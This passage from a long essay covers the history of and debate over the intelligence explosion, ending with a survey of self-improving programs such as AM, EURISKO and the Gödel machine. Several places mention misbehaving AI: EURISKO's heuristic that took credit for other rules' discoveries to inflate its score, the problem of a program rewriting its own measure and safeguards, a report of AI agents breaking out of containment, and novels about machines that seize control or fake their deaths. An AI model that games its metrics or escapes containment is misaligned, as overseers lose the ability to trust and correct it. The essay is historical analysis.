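Gwern also disputes the idea that real problems are as hard as their worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a large set of cities is a hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Naam had cited chemistry and protein folding as problems that stay hard despite enormous gains in computing, but AlphaFold later predicted protein shapes without calculating the exact physics. Nobody knows whether similar shortcuts exist for designing minds. Hertling (2014), in *the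 singularity is still closer than it appears*, reasonably compared the question to a chain of probabilities that nobody can yet estimate well.

Naam (2026) returned to the subject with measurements in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimates that the current loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In terms of Turing's atomic pile, this would mean that each unit of progress leads directly to another 0.1 to 0.2 of a unit. One unit would then become 1.11 to 1.25 units after all later rounds, so AI would add at most a quarter to the progress that came from other sources.

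The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short stretches of the research, each increase in its ability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money, and there was no sign that progress was accelerating.

The last of these was soon out of date. In November 2026 METR reported that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and removed the evidence that METR found most useful, shortly before the company's shares were due to go on sale. But according to Smith, two sceptics, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas,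 also accept that progress has sped up, though they argue that each unit of it costs more than the last.

Naam's estimate describes the loop's strength at one moment. The loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the research, so a weak loop in 2026 does not imply a weak loop later. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that answering the question requires better data.

### Adoption and physical work

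A different objection to the speed and power assumptions applies even if AI becomes extremely capable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors, for example, brought factories only modest benefits until factory owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

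An older post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, makes a similar point about computers. Computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold, but its effect on society and the economy was gradual. People do not want computing for its own sake, and turning it into health or happiness brings sharply diminishing returns.

The American programmer George Hotz bases his version of the argument on his experience of making hardware. *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, written under his pen name, geohot (2026), lists what goes wrong: suppliers send the wrong part, a device fails after twenty minutes, a chip warps in the oven. Making a chip takes three months, and greater intelligence does not shorten the three weeks a ship takes to arrive from China.

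These delays matter less to the software loop that Eth and Davidson describe, because a company can put a new model to work on its own research without waiting for factories or customers. Patel agrees that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that the computer work it does well is a small part of the economy. But he thinks automating AI research could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year.

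The objection is stronger against the power assumption. A system that has made years of progress still needs people, ships and factories to do much outside the data centre, unless it can persuade people to act for it, as Good's machine does.

### Objections that depended on the limits of AI

Some sceptics based their arguments on what AI had not yet done. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that there had been no example of sustained self-improvement in the previous sixty years and that progress was not accelerating. He also compared rising research spending with gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The comparison is poor evidence of diminishing returns, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink as scores approach that limit.

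Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years earlier even cautious computer scientists would have said they should worry if AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Both have now happened. According to Patel, an AI system solved the Millennium problem in 88 hours. These events refute the belief that such abilities were remote, but they don't show that an explosion has begun, because people still directed the research that produced the systems.

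| Sceptical claim | Assumption it attacks | Did it depend on the limits of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The hardest mathematics will stay out of reach | Generality | Yes, and AI has passed the limit |
| AI progress is not accelerating | Compounding | Yes, and METR's report contradicts it for Anthropic |
| AI can do only short stretches of research | Closure | Yes, and the limit is moving |
| Improvement needs many contributors (Hanson) | Closure and power | No |
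| Surroundings limit intelligence (Chollet) | Generality | No |
| Ideas become harder to find (Thorstad) | Compounding | No |
| Better minds are disproportionately hard to design (Naam) | Threshold and compounding | No |
| Adoption and physical work are slow (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Speed and power | Partly, since better robots would weaken it |

The two sides are now closer than Hanson and Yudkowsky were. In November 2026 Ege Erdil, who helped estimate r, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

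## How the idea spread, and explanations of why

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but both thought the question deserved a numerical forecast. For decades after Good's 1965 paper, few academics thought the idea was worth any attention. Until 2012, nobody seems to have cited his 1970 paper on the dangers for its remarks on ultraintelligent machines.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that the idea had become widely popular only in the previous ten years. He credited two books by Kurzweil and a small community that formed on the internet.

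### Novels and a mailing list

Meanwhile, novelists kept the idea in circulation. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists Dennis Feltham Jones's *Colossus* (1966), in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one of the machines improves itself until it can take over the planet. Hollywood filmed the book in 1970. In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads by breaking into computers, makes itself more intelligent, and fakes its death to grow in secret.

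Fiction made the idea familiar but also easier to dismiss. One supporter later suggested introducing Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because people often rejected warnings about AI as "straight out of science fiction". Vinge had first predicted the singularity in print in 1983, ten years before his NASA talk. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he wrote then that nobody could yet predict the technical process that would bring it about, and that this was not important.

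The Extropians, technology enthusiasts who hoped to live indefinitely, provided the first regular forum for discussing the idea. They discussed AI alongside life extension, molecular machines and freezing the dead. They started a magazine in 1988 and a mailing list in 1991. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, hundreds of discussions on the list produced ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early messages private, so it is hard to establish who thought of what.

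### The institute, the summits and the blogs

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and later renamed MIRI, gave the idea a funded organisation. The investor Peter Thiel provided some of its early money (New Statesman, 2025). In 2006 Thiel, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University, and the institute held it every year until 2012. The speakers included established scientists who did not all share the organisers' expectations, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

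Between conferences, the discussion continued on blogs. Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning, and in 2009 Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong. Readers who came to these sites for advice on clear thinking also found arguments about superintelligent machines.

These circles overlapped with the founders of the leading AI companies. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of the founders of DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, and helped connect the company with Thiel. *The end is nigh* (Alton) adds that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman said this in hindsight, and it does not show that OpenAI would not exist without Yudkowsky, but he had no obvious reason to credit one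 of his industry's harshest critics.

More money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Some of its members concluded that preventing a catastrophe caused by AI was among the best uses of their time and money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many projects through the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed along with his exchange, FTX, later that year.

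### Bostrom's readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a much larger audience in July 2014. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists what followed. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. In October Elon Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and Bill Gates soon said he too was concerned about superintelligence. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter signed by many AI experts.

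The letter called research on making AI robust and beneficial "important and timely", which someone could accept without believing in an intelligence explosion. The same is true of a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the Secretary-General of the United Nations responded within two weeks. Neither text mentions self-improvement, and by 2023 the warning about AI had spread further than the argument behind it.

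The American blogger Tim Urban did pass on the argument. In *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, published in January 2015, he drew intelligence as a staircase on which people stand only a little above chimpanzees (Urban, 2015). He wrote that a self-improving machine might need years to climb one step from the chimpanzee's, but perhaps only hours per step once it was two steps above us. Ten steps above us, it might climb four steps every second.

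Urban's staircase makes the compounding and speed assumptions easy to picture but gives no reason to believe them. It also leaves out recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for the difficulty of further improvement. A reader could learn about Bostrom's fastest scenario without realizing that it depended on an unknown quantity.

### Thresholds, workshops and brands

AI companies brought the idea into their own rules through safety frameworks, documents in which a company names dangerous abilities and promises stronger precautions if a model acquires them. By 2025 three leading companies had set thresholds for automated AI research:

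| Document | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown either by a superhuman AI researcher or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Brings about two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024 |
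| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Makes AI progress substantially faster, for example twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Companies revise these documents often, but the 2025 versions adopt two parts of the older idea, closure and speed. None of their thresholds requires gains to compound. OpenAI describes its higher threshold as recursive self-improvement, yet a single fivefold speed-up that lasted several months and then stopped growing could meet it. The thresholds are therefore easier to measure than an intelligence explosion, but crossing one would not show that an explosion had begun.

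In 2026 the companies began to publish figures on their own progress. Fortune reported in September that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. Anthropic uses "led" to mean that Claude can finish most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic encouraged its competitors to publish similar figures, and OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" the same month.

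Academic AI researchers, who had long ignored the idea, also took it up. In April 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main conferences, was due to host what Foom called the first formal workshop devoted to recursive self-improvement. The organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called the plan "unconscionable" and complained that the field was treating the subject like an obscure mathematical problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, accepted that they could have emphasised safety more, but said the research was still at an early stage.

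According to Schmidhuber's *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), start-ups had meanwhile begun to present themselves as recursive self-improvement companies. They were using a phrase from Yudkowsky's warnings as a selling point.

Governments were slower to use the idea. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In the title of the published statement, his office said that humans must remain in control of AI.

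### What AI researchers believe

The best evidence of what researchers think comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

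| View | Number of the 25 |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| It would make other AI risks worse | 18 |
| AI might develop faster than people could understand or control it | 17 |
| Technical limits are a reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| AI systems could not achieve recursive self-improvement | 2 |

The first and fourth rows add up to 36, so at least 11 people must have thought automated AI research was a serious danger and also doubted that it would lead to explosive growth. Holding both views makes sense, because a powerful system could cause harm after only a few rounds of improvement.

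Computing power was the limit people raised most often, with 11 mentioning it. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Everyone at the leading companies said colleagues regularly discussed the subject, with management's encouragement, but a doctoral student said academics who raised it risked ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot".

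The interviewees gave several reasons for the split. Company researchers see new systems first and have watched several predictions of failure turn out wrong. Academics remember decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, and the companies have investors to impress. The interviews cannot show how much each factor contributes.

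The participants are not a representative sample of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% accepted. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People with no interest in the subject were unlikely to be invited and had little reason to accept. Krueger, one of the three authors, is also the critic of the 2026 workshop. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted many of the answers into them.

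Field and colleagues deliberately looked for people who disagreed and do not claim to have found a consensus, so their study is weak evidence of how much of the field agrees. It is good evidence that informed people at the leading companies take the idea seriously, and that doubts are mostly about limits on growth.

### One paragraph of Good

Like most writers on the subject, Field and colleagues trace the idea to Good. His paper is nearly sixty pages long, but most people know only the paragraph in which he defines the ultraintelligent machine and predicts the intelligence explosion. Vinge quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the written version of his 1993 talk, and Yudkowsky began his 2013 paper with it. According to the extract published by Gizmodo, discussions of the singularity rarely omit this paragraph.

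Quotations of the famous paragraph usually leave out the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. That sentence makes the paragraph part of a case for going ahead. The paragraph fits a warning just as well when quoted without it, and Vinge and Yudkowsky both used it that way. An online collection of quotations from Good includes the opening sentence but ends the famous paragraph before the condition that the machine must be docile.

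Early readers did not always separate the two. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that human survival might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over and make people redundant. He evidently took the first possibility from Good's opening.

Quoting a single paragraph also separated Good's prediction from the brain theory that fills most of his paper. This probably helped the prediction spread, because a reader in 1993 or 2013 could ignore an outdated theory of neurons and take away a short argument that seemed complete. The paragraph also made the argument look stronger than it was, since it includes the word "unquestionably" but not Good's 1962 doubts about a ceiling on machine intelligence.

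Later accounts omit other possible ancestors of the idea. Fisher and Severini point to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the growth of coal production. He later extended it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams has little claim to the intelligence explosion, because he didn't have a self-improving machine in mind, but he has at least as good a claim to the singularity as von Neumann. The only evidence that von Neumann used the word is one sentence by Ulam.

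Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, traces recursive self-improvement to his own 1987 diploma thesis rather than to Good's remarks, which he calls "informal and speculative". He says the thesis contained the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement. Its cover has his drawing of a robot pulling itself up by its own bootstraps.

Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in this version, and the strength of his claim depends on the definition of self-improvement. In the 1950s, Samuel's checkers program built on its own earlier improvements, but it could not change its learning method. Schmidhuber counts only systems that can rewrite their own learning method. Under that definition he has a reasonable case against Good, who never described a program that could do it.

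In Good's line, the important question is what happens to people after machines overtake them, while in Schmidhuber's it is how to write a program that learns to learn. The 2026 workshop seems to belong more to Schmidhuber's line, and Zhuge works at KAUST, the Saudi university where Schmidhuber also has a post. This may partly explain why Krueger and the organisers saw the event so differently.

### Why it spread

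One explanation is that the argument was good and later events supported it. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember the objections raised two and four years earlier, which "just turned out to be false". The timing partly fits this explanation. Good's reasoning was available from 1965, but the companies, conferences and governments took it up only as AI systems became able to do some AI research.

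This explains the recent spread much better than the early one. Thiel, DeepMind's founders and Musk all became interested before any AI system could do useful research. Events have also confirmed only part of the claim. Machines can do difficult intellectual work, which many people had doubted, but fast progress in AI is not by itself evidence that the gains compound. Fisher and Severini argue that the remaining disagreement is less about AI than about how technology develops over long periods, a question on which AI researchers have no special authority.

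A second explanation is that a small, well-funded network spread the idea. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued this in 2024 in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe a community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. In their example, a student joins a university society, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading research posted by other members. Each activity leads to the next, and members end up in companies, universities and government.

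The documented history supports this explanation well. The same few people appear on the Extropians' list, at the Singularity Institute, at the summits and in the early histories of DeepMind and OpenAI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual community outside the universities. That would help explain why Field and colleagues found such different attitudes in companies and universities.

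A network can explain how an idea reached people but not why they accepted it. Thiel paid for some of the early work and has since said that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist", so members of the network could draw opposite conclusions from the same argument. People also came to the idea by other routes. Solomonoff worked out his equations in 1985, before the Extropians had a mailing list, and Schmidhuber had his own reasons for wanting programs that improve themselves.

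Critics have also argued that the idea serves the companies' interests. One version of this argument, suggested by some of the more sceptical interviewees, is that promises of runaway progress attract investors. Another version is that warnings of catastrophe encourage regulation that keeps out new competitors. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accused some of the people issuing warnings of being "self-interested opportunists" who would benefit from such regulation.

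A start-up clearly benefits from calling itself a self-improvement company, but commercial interests cannot explain the first forty years, when hardly anyone had anything to sell. The interviews are also some evidence against this explanation, because most participants considered the risk serious even though they were anonymous and many did not work for an AI company. A theory that explains both optimism and alarm by the same motive is hard to test, since nothing a company said could count against it.

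Company interests may matter more for what happens next. Fisher and Severini point out that anyone who believes in transformative AI has a strong reason to build it first. The belief then increases investment, and the faster AI progress that follows makes the belief look better supported. This could happen even if the gains never became large enough for an intelligence explosion.

The last explanation compares the idea to religion. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world: a feeling of not belonging in this world, the hope of a new one, and new bodies to live in it. He found all three in popular books on robotics. Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to escape death by copying their minds into machines, and to bring back the dead as simulations. Kurzweil replied "Not yet" when a film-maker asked him whether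 God exists.

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argued that this background helped the books succeed in the West. He compared the West with Japan, where factories sometimes welcomed their first industrial robots with ceremonies led by Shinto priests, and popular writers described robots as companions rather than successors. Others have found similar themes since. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes LessWrong as a source of implicitly religious ideas, such as "Roko's Basilisk", a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the old promise of escape from the body in today's talk about AI.

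The parallels are real, but they fit Kurzweil much better than Good or the economists, whose models of research returns don't involve people getting new bodies. If Geraci's explanation is right, the idea should also do well wherever Christianity shaped the culture. In interviews by Field and colleagues, people familiar with AI research in China reported widespread scepticism, which fits this explanation, but so did people from Germany and Britain, despite those countries' Christian history. These are the impressions of a few participants, but they suggest that being close to Silicon Valley mattered more than religious background.

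In 2024 Gebru and Torres, a computer scientist and a philosopher, instead traced the values behind the effort to build human-level AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They also argued that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability for present harms. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* explains that they coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of connected movements that includes the Extropians, the singularity's supporters and the effective altruists.

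The connections between these movements are well documented, and Good's 1962 remark about breeding more brilliant people is some evidence for the older link. His argument about machines does not depend on that remark, so someone who finds the remark repellent can still ask whether a machine that is better at design would design an even better machine.

None of these explanations settles whether the idea is true. People who benefit from spreading a claim may still be right, as a company selling fire insurance is when it warns that houses burn down. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci notes that no apocalyptic prophecy has ever come true, which is a reason for doubt, but also that Kurzweil and Moravec, unlike earlier prophets, could point to real machines and past trends.

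How the idea spread affects how much weight to give to the number of people who believe it. If a thousand engineers accept it because they read the same book or forum, their agreement adds little to the arguments they read there. Ten people who reached the same conclusion separately would be better evidence, and so would researchers who changed their minds because of something they measured.

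## Has any program kept improving itself?

Since the 1970s, several researchers have built programs that were meant to keep improving themselves. Their results are the most direct evidence available on the threshold, closure and compounding assumptions. The relevant facts about each program are what it could change, what determined whether a change was good, and whether later gains came more easily than earlier ones.

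### AM runs out of discoveries

Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, wanted a program that would invent its own concepts, which Samuel's checkers program could not do. He finished AM, short for Automated Mathematician, in 1976. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. One heuristic was to look for extreme examples of a concept.

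AM stored each concept as a short LISP program, and made new concepts by altering and combining these programs. It arrived at the natural numbers, then at addition, multiplication and divisors. When it looked for numbers with extremely few divisors, it found the primes. It then proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known all of this for centuries, but Lenat had not put it into the program.

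After about 200 discoveries, the share of AM's new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. It defined things that do not exist, such as numbers that are both odd and even. AM could change its concepts but not its heuristics, and Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers. When he added some better heuristics by hand, the share of good concepts rose only slightly.

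Ken Haase of MIT, who rebuilt parts of the program, found a more specific fault. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) examined the heuristic behind AM's biggest step, from sets to numbers. The heuristic turned lists of the same length into identical rows of tokens, which Lenat then named "numbers". But it could recognise only a few kinds of pattern in lists, and the rows of tokens had no structure left for it to work on, so AM used it only once. Haase argued that a discovery program stalls unless it can use its own results as material for further discoveries. Any recursive process needs this ability, but having it doesn't guarantee that the gains will grow.

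### EURISKO, whose rules could rewrite rules

Lenat began planning EURISKO in 1976. It stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so one heuristic could alter another. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes a heuristic that applied only when all of several conditions held. EURISKO tried a version that needed only one of them. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. After testing them, it kept one that forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and a variant of another.

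This is recursive in the sense used here, because the program improved its own way of making improvements. In a simulation of evolving animals, Lenat also found that progress was quite fast when heuristics guided the mutations but almost stopped when they were random. For instance, because two changes had often appeared together in successful animals, EURISKO began making them together. This is some evidence for the design assumption, at least in a simple artificial world.

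For several years, though, nearly all the heuristics that EURISKO produced were useless or worse. Each heuristic was a rule made of two large blocks of LISP code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and changing a large block usually broke it. Lenat gradually divided the rules into smaller labeled pieces, such as one for anything the rule printed at the end. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce good rules again. EURISKO eventually learned to define some new labels itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. But its ability to improve itself had grown mainly through six years of work by Lenat and his colleagues.

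The results in mathematics were modest. In about 500 hours EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. They included 11 valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new rule for set theory or number theory. Lenat had also wanted the program to rewrite the code that controlled what it did next, but its attempts always produced bugs.

### The fleet tournament

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design fleets of futuristic warships on a fixed budget. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rulebooks by hand. The program then ran about 10,000 simulated battles, compared the winning and losing fleets, and turned the differences into rules for designing the next fleet.

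EURISKO's fleet started with 20 large ships, close to what most human players would bring to the tournament, and finished with 96. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle in July 1981, EURISKO lost 50 ships over four exchanges of fire, while its opponent lost 19 out of 20. The fleet won the national championship in California, although Lenat had never played the game before.

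Many of the winning ideas exploited oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first such hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would help anyone design a real navy.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that in the first year this would have been too little time to find a winning fleet. But by 1982 EURISKO had general rules that still applied, such as choosing designs that were nearly but not quite extreme, and it won again. What it learned for the first tournament therefore made it faster at preparing for the second, but there were only two tournaments, both of the same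 game. The organisers told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped entering.

Each morning, Lenat read the results of EURISKO's overnight run, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that even 40% may be too generous, because Lenat was promoting his software. The post offers no direct evidence for this, but Lenat's own account already shows that the closure assumption was not met.

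It may now be possible to check how much Lenat contributed. In 2023, after his death, a programmer who writes as White_Flame reported finding both programs in a Stanford archive, along with files on the game (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). Another enthusiast has since run EURISKO almost unchanged, so someone could try the fleet problem again without his morning corrections.

### A rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

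EURISKO gave every heuristic a score called Worth, which rose when the heuristic led to valuable results. One of the first heuristics the program wrote for itself soon reached 999 out of 1,000. Lenat examined it and found that when another heuristic produced something valuable, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent, because the rules could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually protected a small amount of code from changes by the rest of the system. A self-improving program needs a measure of improvement, and if it can rewrite that measure, a higher score may not reflect real improvement. But if the program can't change the measure, it can't improve every part of itself.

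Another heuristic classed all heuristics written by the machine as terrible and called for their deletion. EURISKO happened to delete that heuristic early in the process, which solved the problem.

### Three explanations of why it stopped

Lenat changed his mind more than once about what had held his programs back. At first he blamed AM's fixed heuristics. By 1984 he thought the form in which a program stores its ideas mattered even more. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown used this to explain both AM's success and its failure.

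LISP grew out of mathematics, so a short LISP program often describes a useful mathematical idea, and a slightly changed version often describes another. For example, if AM replaced "set" with "list" in its definition of a set of sets, it got a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea. Such changes worked well while definitions were two lines long, so AM's early progress owed a great deal to the choice of LISP. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew to half a page and most changes produced nonsense, which made further discoveries harder.

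Outsiders found these explanations hard to judge. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance.

By 1989 Lenat had a third explanation, that his programs knew too little. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989), he argued that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so "the more you know, the more (and faster) you can learn". This applies the compounding assumption to knowledge. Since 1984 he had been running Cyc, a project to write down everyday facts by hand, which by then had about half a million entries. He expected Cyc to know enough to learn mostly on its own by about the end of 1994, but people were still adding knowledge by hand long afterwards.

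### Schmidhuber's programs that learn to learn

Schmidhuber's approach was to make the learning method part of what the program learns. His 1987 thesis started from genetic programming, in which a computer creates many programs, keeps the best and varies them to produce more. The method for varying programs is also a program, so he proposed evolving better versions of it. A further level could evolve the method used to evolve those versions, and so on.

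Each added level still needs a way to score its results. To score a method of varying programs, the computer has to evolve many ordinary programs with it and measure how good they are. If that takes 1,000 trials, testing 1,000 methods takes a million, and testing 1,000 ways of varying those methods takes a billion. The gains from each extra level would have to be very large to justify the extra computation.

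In 1994 Schmidhuber proposed a program that learns from one continuous run instead of repeated trials. Its policy, the set of probabilities that determine what it does next, includes instructions for changing those probabilities, so the program can change how it changes itself. A separate procedure, later called the success-story algorithm, checks whether the changes have helped by comparing how fast the program has earned rewards since each one. It undoes recent changes unless the rate has gone up with each change.

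Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours and earned 5,000 points, an average of 5 an hour. It changed itself after 400 hours and again after 700. It has averaged 6 points an hour since the first change and 5 since the second. The procedure undoes the second change because 5 is less than 6, and keeps the first because 6 is more than the average of 5 over the whole run.

This credits each change with everything that follows it, so a change that only prepares for better ones can survive. But it only requires the rate of reward to rise, not to accelerate, so a program could pass every check while improving more and more slowly. Schmidhuber reports that the method worked well in challenging experiments when computing cost 100,000 times as much as today. He now thinks full recursive self-improvement will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world.

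### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber described a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. One part of its software does the machine's ordinary work while the other searches for proofs, and the two share the computer's time. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, entire program, surroundings and utility function, the score it has to maximise.

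To adopt a rewrite, the machine must prove that switching to it now has a higher expected score than keeping the present program and continuing to search. If it finds a proof, it makes the switch. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose that the machine earns 10 points a day and has 100 days left. A possible rewrite takes a day to install and raises earnings to 11 points a day, but it deletes the proof searcher to save memory:

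Never changing: 100 × 10 = 1,000 points

Switching now: 99 × 11 = 1,089 points

If the searcher kept running, however, it would find a rewrite worth 13 points a day after ten days:

Waiting: (10 × 10) + (89 × 13) = 1,257 points

The machine will not make the early switch, because the statement it would have to prove is false. The proof therefore accounts for improvements the machine might make later. Neither EURISKO nor the success-story algorithm protected against a change that looks good now but rules out a better one.

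Nobody has turned this guarantee into a machine that improves much in practice, for three main reasons. The first is that the simplest search goes through possible programs and proofs one by one, and there are far too many. A program of only 1,000 binary digits, about as much as Turing wrote in a day, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible versions. Yampolskiy describes this kind of search as optimal in theory but not feasible in practice.

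Proof also requires facts that nobody can write down as axioms. For example, whether a new search tool would improve a program that fixes software depends on the faults the program will encounter. Anyone can install the tool and test it, but proving beforehand that it would help requires axioms that describe future users and their software in enough detail.

Some improvements cannot be proved to be improvements. Zhang and colleagues show that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether it is an improvement. A Gödel machine leaves itself unchanged whenever it cannot find a proof. This is safe, but the machine will almost never improve if it rarely finds one.

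The guarantee also depends on people choosing the right utility function. A machine with the goal of Wiener's bottle factory, to make as many bottles as possible, could correctly prove that a rewrite would produce more bottles even if people didn't want more.

### Language models in the loop

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one could build a workable version of the Gödel machine until powerful language models arrived. The systems that followed dropped the requirement to prove that a change would help before making it. A language model suggests a change, and the system keeps it if it scores well on a test. Because language models are trained on a great deal of code, their suggestions work far more often than random changes.

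In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer. It began with a short program, the improver, which prompted a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs. The model produced known search methods, such as combining parts of good solutions.

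The improver got better over a few rounds with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. This resembles von Neumann's threshold, since whether the same loop helped or hurt the improver depended on the ability of the model inside it. The evidence is slight, because it comes from a few models and simple problems. The language model itself never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues did not call the system full recursive self-improvement.

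### The Darwin Gödel Machine

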